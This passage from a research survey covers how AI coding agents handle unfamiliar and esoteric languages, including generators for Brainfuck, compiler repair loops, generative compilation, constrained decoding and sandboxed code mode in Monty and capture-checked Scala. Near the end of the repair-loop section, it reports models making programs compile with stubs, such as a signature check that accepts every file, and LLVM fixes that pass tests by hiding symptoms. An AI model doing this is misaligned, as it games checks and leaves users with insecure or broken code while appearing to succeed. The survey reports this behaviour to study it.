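The drop may slightly overstate the value of generators. The researchers enforced the rule by removing the agents' access to the command line, which also stopped them from writing other scripts, such as ones that test a program on many inputs. Even under this rule, the scores of 27 and 29 are far above the 10 and 11 that the March agents achieved, so generators explain much of the improvement in Brainfuck but not all of it.

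Agents can also write the generator in languages other than Python. With JavaScript, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck tasks and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77. With Rust, a stricter language, they solved 55 and 79. An agent apparently needs some language that it can write well and run.

The choice of harness mattered little here. When Sharma and colleagues ran the two agents in OpenCode instead of their developers' own harnesses, each agent solved one or two fewer tasks per language. By contrast, Davidovich and colleagues found that changing the harness halved GPT-5.6 Luna's score on Terminal-Bench. The harness may matter less on EsoLang-Bench because its tasks are short and need only a few simple commands.

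### Advice, helper code and extra test runs

Weaker agents might fail because they never think of writing a generator, or because they can't write one that works. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents two kinds of help. The first was about two pages of advice based on Opus's session. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, test negative and very large inputs, and correct the generator instead of the generated code. The second was the same advice plus some notes and a small library of working code that contained no solutions to the tasks.

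The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 80.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |

Advice made little difference to any agent. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus's unaided score in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. Evidently, Sonnet could use a generator but had trouble building the basic parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 could not use the parts even when it had them.

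The Befunge-98 library contained a small Python simulator that runs Befunge-98 programs, rather than a generator. The agents already had an interpreter, so it is surprising that the library raised GPT-5.4 mini from 15 to 64. It may have helped because the agent could call the simulator from its own scripts and check many inputs at once, or study the code to see exactly what each command does. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

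Written guidance can still help. The short Cangjie guide that Cheng and colleagues tested worked well because it supplied rules the models lacked. In the June study, every agent already had the rules, and the advice added only a strategy.

More interpreter runs helped only the agents that were already making progress. Sharma and colleagues limited the agents to 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs per task, or set no limit. As the limit rose, Claude Opus 4.6 improved in both languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck. Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved many more than four tasks in either language. With a limit of 30, Opus needed more than nine runs for only a few of the Brainfuck tasks it solved, and the largest group took three or fewer.

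On the first 20 tasks in each language, Opus solved all 20 with fewer tokens than Sonnet used, and in Befunge-98 it needed about half as many, so the stronger agents were not simply writing more. Building a generator takes effort at first but reduces the work on every later task.

### Do these results apply to a company's own language?

The designers of these languages made them difficult on purpose, so a low score reflects more than a lack of familiarity. Even a person who knows all eight Brainfuck commands will find it laborious to sort a list with them. Neither study measured how well people do.

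A language's difficulty seems to affect the scores more than its rarity does. Brainfuck was the hardest of the four languages, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents, even though it is the most common of them on GitHub. In May 2026, Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 GitHub repositories tagged as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace, 86 as Befunge-98 and 11 as Shakespeare.

The languages are also not completely new to the models. Their rules have been public for more than 20 years, and people have published programs in all of them. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the training data of the closed models, so they do not claim that the agents had never seen these languages. Some of what looks like learning during the session may be recall. Sharma and colleagues suggest inventing a new language for a cleaner test. The June study is better evidence that agents can build tools for an awkward language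 than that they can work out unknown rules.

A company's private language is usually easier to write than Brainfuck. It tends to have variables and functions and to resemble a language the model already knows, so an agent may have less need for a generator. The strongest agents could write programs directly in the Shakespeare programming language, which has named characters that hold values.

Examples may also help more than they did in March. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025) tested languages that include Pyth, a very terse relative of Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Wang, Amjith and colleagues also describe a low-effort way to get more examples, in which people check the model's solutions and the correct ones go into later prompts.

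A private language can be harder in other respects. The June agents had complete rules, an interpreter they could run freely and tasks with one right answer. A company's documentation may be out of date, and a test run may be slow or may change live data. Some restricted environments do not let an agent run Python, so it would have to write the private language directly, like the agents that had to write Brainfuck directly.

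The benchmark also doesn't measure how hard the generated code is to read or maintain. An engineer can't realistically review 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck. A company that lets agents generate code in its own language would need to keep the generator, review it as the real source, and regenerate the output after each change.

The result about helper code is probably the most useful one for such a company. If a mid-range agent struggles with a private language, a small set of tested functions or a simulator may help far more than more written advice. A stronger model or an engineer could write these once for other agents to reuse. The company would still have to test this with its own agent, because the same library that raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 tasks to 64 raised Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7.

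## How much do compile-error repair loops fix, and where do they stall?

A compiler's error messages reflect the exact version of the language and libraries in use, so they can give a model facts it never learned or remembers wrongly. When a loop returns these messages to the model, most compile errors disappear within a few rounds. Many loops stall on programs that compile but give the wrong result, which are much harder to repair.

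### The loop, step by step

Most repair loops follow roughly this procedure:

```
program = generate(task)
rounds = 0
while True:
    errors = compile(program) or run_tests(program)
    if not errors:
        return program
    if rounds == limit:
        return "unsolved"
    program = revise(task, program, errors)
    rounds = rounds + 1
```

The tests run only if the compiler finds no errors. In the `revise` step, the model receives the task, its last program and the error messages. The limit keeps the loop from running forever, and developers often choose it without evidence, according to Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*

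*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind for Java, with a limit of five retries. If errors persist, the loop makes the model's sampling slightly more random so the model is less likely to repeat itself. GPT-4o mini solved 71.7% of 164 short problems with its first program, 76.4% after repairing compile errors, and 79.5% after also repairing failures on example tests. Further checks, including tests that the software generated, raised the score to 80.9%.

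Feedback also seems to help more than a worked example. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six small or older models in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Two rounds of feedback consistently produced more correct programs, while adding one example to the prompt made little difference.

### Missing names are easier to fix than wrong logic

Two studies measured how often models repair each kind of error. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to four repair rounds on short Python problems. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) gave four models up to ten attempts at each of 32 difficult LeetCode problems, in both Python and Java.

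| Kind of error | Fixed, Arimbur | Fixed, Zhang and Kothari |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | about 77% | – |
| Syntax error | about 66% | – |
| Any compile error | – | 88% (15 of 17) |
| Crash while running | – | 61% (28 of 46) |
| Wrong result | about 45% | 34% (407 of 1,184) |
| Too slow | – | 20% (46 of 230) |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed if the next program passes more tests, even if it still fails some. Their sample of compile errors is also tiny. The figure for crashes combines Python, where models fixed 24 of 29, with Java, where they fixed 4 of 17. Ten of the Java crashes came from GPT-4.1 mini, which fixed none of them. Even so, both studies found that wrong results are harder to repair than errors a compiler can catch.

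Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain this difference in terms of information. If a mistake is equally likely to be on any line of a 32-line program, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, equivalent to five yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of possible lines. A compile error that identifies the faulty line provides all five bits, while a message that only reports a failed test provides at most one.

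A visible test gives more information than that, because its message includes the expected and actual results, but it still doesn't locate the mistake. If a function adds up the odd numbers in a list when the task asked for the even ones, the program runs normally, and the error message points to the line of the test that compared the totals. It would point to that line wherever the mistake was.

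In an unfamiliar language, knowing where an error is may not be enough to fix it. A message that a function doesn't exist rarely gives the name of the right one. A capable model can often get around this by writing the missing function itself, but it can't get around a misunderstanding of the task that way. The wording of the messages may matter too. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, point out that language developers have designed error messages only for human programmers.

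Reasoning helps with the harder errors. In Zhang and Kothari's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, fixed 52% to 60% of wrong results, compared with 24% to 31% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which don't. Arimbur found a similar effect from changing only the prompt. With instructions to work out the cause of an error before correcting it, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 percentage points over two repair rounds, compared with 6.7 without them, although scores also varied somewhat between runs.

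### GPT-5 and the Idris compiler

Idris is a good test of compiler feedback because it is rare and strict. It had only 2,275 GitHub repositories when *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on it. Its types can contain values, so a function can require a list of exactly three numbers, and the compiler will reject a program that might pass it a list of four.

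The tasks were all 56 Idris exercises on Exercism, a website for learning programming languages, apart from the introductory one. GPT-5 solved 22 of them with its first program. It solved 45 of 50 matching exercises in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, which is less common but has far more public code than Idris. Li and Krishnamachari then tried several kinds of help separately on the unsolved exercises.

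| Help | Total solved | Share solved (%) | Gain stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 39 | – |
| Exercism's test feedback, one round | 27 | 48 | 4 |
| Exercism's test feedback, five rounds | 27 | 48 | 4 |
| A manual of common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 | 54 | 7 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| Local compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 | 96 | 31 |

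The paper reports a gain of four from 22 to 27, which should be five, and each of its other gains is also one too low. It lists 33 exercises as left after the first attempt, but 56 minus 22 is 34. The figures would all agree if GPT-5 had initially solved 23, so the mistake probably involves a single exercise and doesn't affect the conclusions.

A bigger problem is that the last method both used the compiler's messages and allowed up to 20 rounds, compared with one or five for the test feedback. The two kinds of feedback also probably overlapped. GPT-5 wrote its manual from the errors in the first round of testing, which included syntax errors and missing libraries, so Exercism's feedback probably contained some compiler output.

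The results for one and five rounds give some idea of whether extra rounds alone could explain the improvement. In the first round, test feedback fixed 5 of the 34 unsolved exercises. If every round had the same independent chance of fixing each remaining exercise, the expected number fixed after five rounds would be

34 × (1 − (29/34)⁵) ≈ 18.7

The actual number was still five. If the rounds had been independent, the chance of fixing none of the other 29 exercises in four more rounds would have been about one in 100 million. GPT-5 must have been unable, or at least very unlikely, to fix those exercises with this feedback.

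This plateau suggests that 15 more rounds of the same feedback would have added little, so the compiler's messages probably account for much of the jump to 54. The higher limit was also necessary, because five rounds would probably have left many exercises unsolved even with those messages. Li and Krishnamachari's linear fit of attempts against solution length gives about 8.5 attempts for a 40-line solution. Separating the two effects would require testing both kinds of feedback with the same limit.

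GPT-5 had more trouble with Idris's names and libraries than with its advanced types. Of about 355 compiler errors in the first attempts, 123 were undefined names and 111 were ambiguous expressions, which often arise when a program's own function has the same name as one in the standard library. Only 11 were type mismatches. In an exercise called Bob, which requires a program to reply to remarks, GPT-5's first program contained this line:

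```
| otherwise = "Whatever."
```

This is the style of Haskell, a better-known relative of Idris. After five rounds, GPT-5 had replaced it with `if` and `else`, removed imports that didn't work, and written its own functions for examining characters. The program then passed every test.

Two exercises remained unsolved after 20 rounds. In both, GPT-5's attempts to fix one error caused new ones in helper functions, types and the code that ran the tests, so the program never settled into a version that compiled. Unlike at the earlier plateau, the compiler kept supplying new information, but GPT-5's changes did as much harm as good.

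The 96% may overstate how well GPT-5 would do on new Idris problems, because the exercises and many solutions to them are public and GPT-5 may have seen some of them in training. That would not explain the difference between the methods, since all of them used the same model and exercises.

### Why more rounds stop helping

Most loops plateau quickly. Kiecker and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini in six set-ups for generating code, writing tests and translating between languages, with up to ten repairs allowed. The first three or four repairs produced most of the improvement, and the gains were close to zero after five to seven. In one of the slower set-ups, which generated tests for Java programs, the third repair raised the number of completed tasks by 11.5% and the seventh by 1.0%. Arimbur found that the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain.

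Some of the gain in the first repair round comes from information that was missing from the original prompt, so a loop can look impressive because the first attempt was unnecessarily difficult. Kiecker and colleagues ran one tool both with and without the tests in its first prompt. The first repair raised the completion rate almost tenfold when the model received the tests only after failing them, but by only 4.6% when it had them from the start.

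Later repair rounds fix little because the easy errors are already gone. Adnan and Kuhn ran four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, through a loop of five repair rounds. Depending on the benchmark, 79% to 100% of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong result. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many libraries, the models returned the program unchanged in 28% of repair attempts.

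Starting again can work better than another repair. Adnan and Kuhn looked at 1,014 BigCodeBench cases in which a model had failed all six attempts in the loop. Given six new attempts with no feedback, the model solved 227 (22.4%). In the loop, it had kept revising a bad first program and missed solutions it was capable of writing.

Giving the model the program's intermediate values also helped. Adnan and Kuhn added these to the code as comments, so that a line inside a loop might look like this:

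```
total = total + n    # 1, 3, 6
```

With these comments, the models returned unchanged programs in only 8% of repair attempts and solved 299 of the 1,014 cases (29.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7%). On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder algorithmic problems, the comments did not help, and new attempts solved slightly more cases (29 of 449, compared with 22). If the model has chosen the wrong algorithm, the recorded values only show that algorithm working as written.

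Repair is still more efficient than starting afresh for many errors. Arimbur compared up to five attempts in a repair loop with five independent programs on HumanEval. The loop used fewer tokens with all four models. It did better for two of them, tied for one and did worse for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. In one of Zhang and Kothari's tasks, however, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs in a row that exceeded the time limit, and nine of them passed exactly the same percentage of tests. A sensible procedure would therefore repair compile errors but start afresh when the same wrong result keeps coming back.

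All of these plateaus were measured with models that are no longer among the strongest, and most were in familiar languages. The Idris loop stayed useful for much longer, perhaps because each correction let the compiler get far enough to find the next error. A higher limit on repair attempts may not help a weak model at all, since the agents writing Brainfuck gained nothing from extra interpreter runs.

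### Checking a program before it is finished

An ordinary loop waits for a complete program before compiling it, so a mistake near the top can affect everything the model writes after it. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to run the compiler while the model is still writing, and tested it in July 2026 on Rust, a language with strict rules about how programs use memory.

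Here is a slightly simplified version of their example. The function should remove a four-character label from the start of a message and check whether the label is "HIGH". The model has just written the dot on the last line:

```
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    let prio = tag.
```

The `&` means that `tag` borrows the first four characters of `msg` instead of copying them. The next line deletes those characters. Rust forbids changing a value while it is still borrowed, because `tag` would then refer to deleted text. The deletion is legal if the program never uses `tag` again, so the error becomes unavoidable only at the dot, after which the program must use `tag`.

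The compiler can't check this fragment because it stops in the middle of a line. Generative compilation first turns it into a complete program:

```
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    &tag;
    hole_val()
}
```

The software has dropped the unfinished `let prio =`, kept the use of `tag`, and added a closing brace. `hole_val()` is a placeholder that the compiler accepts as a value of any type. It stands for the code the model hasn't written yet. The ordinary Rust compiler now finds the borrowing error, and the software translates the message so that it refers to the model's original lines. The model receives its unfinished program and the message, but never sees the placeholder. It starts again and copies the label instead of borrowing it:

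```
let tag = msg[..4].to_string();
```

The software must not reject a fragment that later code could still make valid, such as a call to a function that the program defines further down. It therefore ignores certain errors, including undefined names, until the file is complete or the missing code can no longer appear. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that their method never rejects a fixable fragment in a small model of Rust, but only informal arguments for the full language.

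The experiments covered seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.7 Code, on two tasks. One was to translate C libraries into Rust, using 20 libraries chosen because the screening models often failed on them. The other consisted of 30 small programs that each depended on a recently changed Rust library. Models could receive up to 15 or 20 rounds of feedback after generation, depending on the task. With generative compilation, a model could restart up to ten times while writing and then use the remaining rounds for ordinary feedback.

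The table shows averages over the seven models, calculated from their individual scores.

| Measure | No feedback (%) | Feedback afterwards (%) | Feedback during generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with compiler errors, both tasks | 65.9 | 20.7 | 13.1 |
| Programs with compiler errors, changed libraries | 69.5 | 22.9 | 13.6 |
| Programs that pass the tests, both tasks | 26.4 | 59.5 | 63.0 |
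| Programs that pass the tests, C translation | 24.5 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Programs that pass the tests, changed libraries | 28.3 | 69.3 | 73.6 |

Most of the benefit came from ordinary compiler feedback, which more than doubled the share of working programs. Generative compilation, which provides the feedback earlier, added another 3.5 percentage points. It cut the share of programs with compiler errors by 7.6 points, so over half of the additional programs that compiled still failed their tests. The share that compiled but did not work rose from 8% without feedback to 20% with ordinary feedback and 24% with generative compilation.

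The results on changed libraries suggest that compiler feedback can help when a model's knowledge is outdated. The compiler checks code against the installed version, so its messages can expose a wrong argument even when the model writes code for an older one. GLM 5.2 gained the most from earlier feedback, rising from 53.3% to 71.7% of programs correct. Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 85.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one program out of 60, and Qwen3.5 9B fell from 48.3% to 41.7%.

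Generative compilation, which gives feedback during generation, also took less time on average than giving feedback afterwards. It added 135 seconds per task compared with no feedback, while feedback afterwards added 233. The saving came mainly from models that needed many rounds. Qwen3.5 9B's average time for a C translation fell from 879 to 357 seconds, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 took slightly longer.

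The early messages were shorter and arrived closer to the mistake. In a separate replay of 961 faulty files, generative compilation reported the first error a median of 3 lines after it occurred, compared with 89 lines for a check at the end. It reported undefined names much later, because a definition could still have followed. Errors from invented functions can be delayed for the same reason, so the method may help less with them than with wrong arguments or types.

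### Preventing errors instead of repairing them

Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens during generation, eliminated invented endpoints and arguments in the web requests that Maninger and colleagues tested. Applying it to a full programming language is harder because the software must check after each token whether the unfinished program could still become valid.

A language's grammar is relatively simple to check. Types and other rules about meaning are much more complex and slower to check, as *AGDecode* (2026) points out. Existing systems therefore tend to cover only part of a language. For example, *ChopChop* (2025) can guarantee correct types in a subset of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types.

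An incomplete checker can make models less likely to write correct programs. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a TypeScript type checker that doesn't support certain features, including calls to functions defined later in the file. Six models wrote solutions to HumanEval problems with and without this constraint. Programs written without it passed the tests more often in every comparison, although the difference was not always statistically significant. For instance, at the least random sampling setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the checker and 72.3% with it.

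In one task, the best continuation was a call to `isPalindrome`, which the model would have defined later in the program. The checker allowed `is` but blocked the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. The program had correct types but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

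Constrained decoding helped when the checker covered the whole language. Biagiola and colleagues tested it on TOML, a simple configuration file format. A complete checker raised the share of correct outputs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%. A restricted API with a short, fixed list of operations is probably closer to TOML than to TypeScript in how easily a checker can cover all of it, so constrained decoding may suit it well.

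| | Feedback afterwards | Generative compilation | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the check | After a complete program | During generation | Before accepting each token |
| Explanation for the model | Compiler messages | Compiler messages | None |
| Changes to earlier code | Yes | Yes, by restarting | No |
| Access to token probabilities | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Extra software | Very little | A tool to complete fragments | A checker for unfinished programs |

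The Rust example shows why an explanation matters. Constrained decoding would block the dot after `tag`, but the real mistake is two lines earlier, where the model can no longer change it. The only valid continuations would be odd, such as calling a function whose name begins with "tag" and defining it later. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues could not test this directly because they know of no constrained decoder for Rust.

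### What a successful compile cannot show

A program can compile because the model removed the difficult part. Suppose the compiler reports that the function `check_signature` doesn't exist. A model that can't find the real function might add this one:

```
fn check_signature(_file: &[u8]) -> bool {
    true
}
```

The error disappears, and the program now accepts every file, including forged ones. Programmers call such a stand-in a stub. Writing a missing function is sometimes the right repair, as it was in the Bob exercise, but the compiler cannot distinguish a real function from an empty one of the same type.

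In *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a reasoning model wrote 740 small programs for testing vehicle software, and 473 compiled at the first attempt. A repair loop got all 740 to compile after an average of 1.2 rounds, largely because the model replaced missing parts of the vehicle software with stubs. Only 289 of the programs then linked, meaning that their compiled code could be joined to the libraries it needed. When the model had less information about the vehicle software, more programs linked (315) because their stubs were simpler and depended on less of the real code.

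A loop that also runs tests can catch many stubs, but only if the tests exercise the missing behaviour. Even good tests can let a bad repair through. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), GPT-5 wrote fixes for reported bugs in LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers. An expert reviewed the fixes that passed LLVM's tests and judged more than 60% of them invalid, which left 20.1% of the bugs properly fixed. The tests usually covered the symptom in the bug report, so a change that hid the symptom could pass without correcting the cause.

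## Can models write working code in a language subset designed for security?

Models can usually write short, working programs in a security-restricted language if they have good documentation and can read the error messages. In a March 2026 experiment, agents did about as well in a restricted form of Scala as with ordinary tool calls. Rules about where data may go can lower task success far more than the restricted language does.

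### Why run model-written code in a small language?

An agent's harness offers the model tools, which are functions such as one that looks up an order. With ordinary tool calling, the model requests a call, reads the result and requests the next one. In code mode, the model writes a program that makes several calls, and the harness runs the whole program. When Pydantic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare the weather in London and Paris, tool calling took four exchanges with the model and 12.2 seconds, while code mode took two exchanges and 9.1 seconds. The comparison covers only one easy task, and Pydantic develops a code-mode product.

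A program can do more damage than a single call, so it needs limits. A designer can start with a full computer and block the dangerous parts, as operating-system restrictions do, or start with a language that can only calculate, then add operations to it one at a time. The second approach is safer when the designer forgets something, because the result is a missing feature instead of a security hole.

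A small interpreter also starts quickly. Pydantic's *Monty* reports start times of 0.8 milliseconds for a new Monty sandbox and 195 milliseconds for a Docker container, although the Monty sandbox comes from a pool that is already running and the Docker container starts from scratch.

The table shows what two restricted languages leave out. Safe mode is a restricted form of Scala 3, a typed general-purpose language.

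| Feature | Risk | Monty | Scala's safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct file and network access | A program can read or send anything that the machine can | Only through functions and folders that the developer supplies | Only through a supplied library |
| Free choice of imports | A package may have its own access to files or the network | 32 bundled modules and no third-party packages | Only library code that counts as safe |
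| Reflection (inspecting or changing the program while it runs) | Nobody can tell in advance what the program will use | No `globals` or `__import__`, and functions don't know their own names | Forbidden |
| Unchecked casts (treating a value as another type without a check) | The compiler's guarantees no longer hold | Not applicable | Forbidden |

A language subset can lack features for reasons other than security. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, Monty leaves out modules such as `socket` and `subprocess` because they would breach the sandbox, but it lacks some others because nobody has implemented them yet.

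### A subset that keeps growing

Monty is designed to behave like CPython 3.14 for the features it supports, and Pydantic documents the exceptions. Monty now supports functions, simple classes, inheritance, `match` statements, and asynchronous code. It still lacks generator functions (which use `yield`), `del`, custom exception types, and method decorators such as `@property`.

The list was much shorter earlier in 2026. In February, Monty did not support class definitions. A later version of the documentation, Pydantic's *The Python Subset*, lists simple classes but no inheritance or `match`, and only 13 modules. Pydantic asks users to report any Python feature that models try to use, and promises to add it. Monty is therefore moving closer to the Python that models already write, which leaves them less to learn.

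Rapid change also makes instructions outdated. *Monty Sandbox*, a set of prompt rules from another project, forbids `open` and `eval`, both of which Monty now has. Even Pydantic's pages contradict each other on whether a program can use `import *`. An unnecessary prohibition does little harm because the model just writes a slightly longer program, but if the instructions omit a real restriction, it will show up only as an error.

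### One rejected program and its rewrite

Suppose a user wants the total value of all unpaid orders, and the developer has supplied a function `get_orders` that returns one page of orders at a time. A model used to ordinary Python might write a generator, a function that produces values one by one:

```
def unpaid_totals():
    page = 1
    orders = get_orders(page=page)
    while orders:
        for order in orders:
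            if not order['paid']:
                yield order['total']
        page += 1
        orders = get_orders(page=page)

sum(unpaid_totals())
```

Monty rejects `yield` with a `NotImplementedError` before it fetches any orders. The simplest repair is to collect the values in a list:

```
def unpaid_totals():
    totals = []
    page = 1
    orders = get_orders(page=page)
    while orders:
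        for order in orders:
            if not order['paid']:
                totals.append(order['total'])
        page += 1
        orders = get_orders(page=page)
    return totals

sum(unpaid_totals())
```

Both versions would give the same total in CPython, but replacing a generator with a list isn't always equivalent. If the user had wanted only the first unpaid order, the generator could have stopped there, while the list version would fetch every page. With enough pages, those fetches could exceed the default limit of 100 tool calls per program given in Pydantic's *Code Mode*, the documentation for the tool that connects Monty to an agent.

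Code Mode returns the value of a program's final expression. An assignment is not an expression in Python, so if the model had ended with `result = sum(unpaid_totals())`, the program would have run without error but returned an empty result, `{}`.

### Do models recover as easily as supporters expect?

Monty's supporters expect models to make such repairs easily. Willison argued in *pydantic/monty*, a February 2026 blog post, that Monty's lack of classes was not a problem, because a model could read the error and try again. This is a reasonable hypothesis, since repair loops fix most compile errors in ordinary languages, but the post gives no measurements.

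A model can recover from an error only if the error message is clear. In May, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine Monty for *pydantic-monty investigation*, and it found that unsupported features generally produce clean, structured errors. Code Mode sends these errors back to the model and allows three retries by default. If a program fails after it has called some tools, the error message can list those calls so that the model can avoid repeating an action such as sending an email. Pydantic gives no figures for how often programs fail or retries succeed.

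The best test would give a model the same tasks in Monty and in ordinary Python. An online benchmark, *Tool-calling agent evaluation*, uses this design and adds direct tool calling as a third condition. It runs each combination five times, and another model judges whether the agent made the right changes. Because the model writes Python in both Monty and CPython, comparing those two conditions comes close to isolating the effect of the subset. However, an overall score can't show whether a run failed because of an unsupported feature or for some other reason. Testing Willison's hypothesis directly would require counting the rejected programs and how many of them the model repaired.

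The difficulty probably depends on what the subset leaves out. Replacing `yield` takes a few small edits, but a model that would normally combine two large tables with pandas has to write the equivalent code itself if pandas is unavailable, which creates more chances for mistakes that produce no error message.

### Permissions in a Scala function's type

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed measurements for Scala. It presents TACIT, a system that compiles and runs model-written Scala 3. TACIT uses capture checking, an experimental feature that lets the compiler track what each piece of code has permission to do.

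The permissions are ordinary values known as capabilities. For example, code that holds a `FileSystem` value can open files in one folder, and code without such a value can't open any. A function's type states which capabilities it may use:

| Type | Functions it accepts |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | Take text, return a whole number and use no capabilities |
| `String ->{log} Int` | May also use the capability `log` |
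| `String => Int` | May use any capabilities |

TACIT uses these types to protect confidential data. It puts each confidential value in a wrapper, `Classified`, and a program can process the contents only through functions such as `map`:

```
def map[B](op: T -> B): Classified[B]
```

`T` is the type of the hidden value and `B` is the type of the result. The thin arrow requires `op` to use no capabilities, so it can calculate but can't write to a file or contact a server. A program can convert a confidential text to capital letters this way, but it can't print the text, because printing requires a capability:

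```
secret.map { text => println(text) }
Found:    (text: String) ->{x$1} Unit
Required: String -> Unit
```

`Unit` means the function returns nothing useful, and `x$1` is the compiler's name for the printing capability. Programmers often print a value to see what it looks like, so a model that debugs the same way could easily make this mistake.

Safe mode prevents programs from bypassing these checks. It forbids unchecked casts, reflection and Scala's own unsafe features. Programs must also handle missing values explicitly and can call only library code that counts as safe. Models can use the rest of the language, including recursion and functions that take other functions as arguments.

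### How the models learned the API

Capture checking is so new that little public code uses it. Odersky and colleagues therefore had to explain it in their prompts, and they did so differently in each experiment.

For customer-service tasks, the prompt listed every data type and function with a short description. It also included instructions not to import anything, to print any value the model needed to see, and to correct the code after an error. For software project tasks, the prompt gave a short working example, and the model could call `show_interface` to read the full API with comments and more examples.

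A third prompt, for office and banking tasks, had about 170 lines before the list of functions. It included warnings about specific mistakes. For example, it instructed models always to use braces, because Scala accepts `xs.map { x => x + 1 }` but a similar one-line form with a colon instead of braces is an error.

The results therefore apply to models given careful instructions. Odersky and colleagues did not test how much worse the models would do with a shorter prompt. The supporting software also adds work for developers. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and retail tasks each needed a few hundred more.

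### Restricted Scala against ordinary tool calls

The customer-service tasks come from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Three open models attempted every task ten times with ordinary tool calls and ten times by writing Scala. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of tasks solved, and the last two give the percentage of Scala programs that needed at least one retry.

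| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala | Retries, airline | Retries, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 1.43 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 7.93 | 1.57 |

Scala did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the same method would do better in all six only about 3% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the models attempted the same tasks, so the evidence for a real gain is weaker than that figure suggests. The results are still fairly good evidence against a large loss.

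Odersky and colleagues attribute the gain to typed results and compiler messages, which give the model clearer information than raw data does, but they did not test this explanation. The Scala agents could also combine several calls in one program, which might help in any language. Measuring the effect of the restrictions alone would require comparing safe mode with ordinary Scala.

The customer-service tasks also barely exercised the permission system. None of the function signatures in those prompts mentions a capability. The model sees functions such as this one:

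```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

These results say more about typed Scala than about whether models can work with tracked permissions.

SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, tests that better because the agent has to use files and shell commands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.3% with the standard tools of OpenCode, a coding agent, and 41.7% when it had to do everything through TACIT. The difference is five problems and could easily be due to chance. Odersky and colleagues suggest that general coding relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's API.

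All three models are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may need fewer retries.

### Which programs the compiler rejected

Most programs compiled on the first attempt, and the rest needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Compilation took less than a second, so most of the time added by retries was spent generating new code.

The retry rates are per program, so a task that takes more programs is more likely to need a retry. If each task took ten independent programs, 56% of tasks would need at least one retry at the highest rate (7.93%), and 3% would at the lowest (0.32%).

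Some recurring errors were unrelated to security. In Scala's interpolated strings, a dollar sign marks a variable, so printing "$50" requires writing `$$50`. Models often left out the second dollar sign.

Other errors came from safe mode's strict treatment of missing values. One agent wrote a program that looked up a customer's reservations and used `null`, Scala's value for "nothing", whenever a lookup failed. It then selected the cancelled ones:

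```
r => r != null && r.status.contains("cancelled")
```

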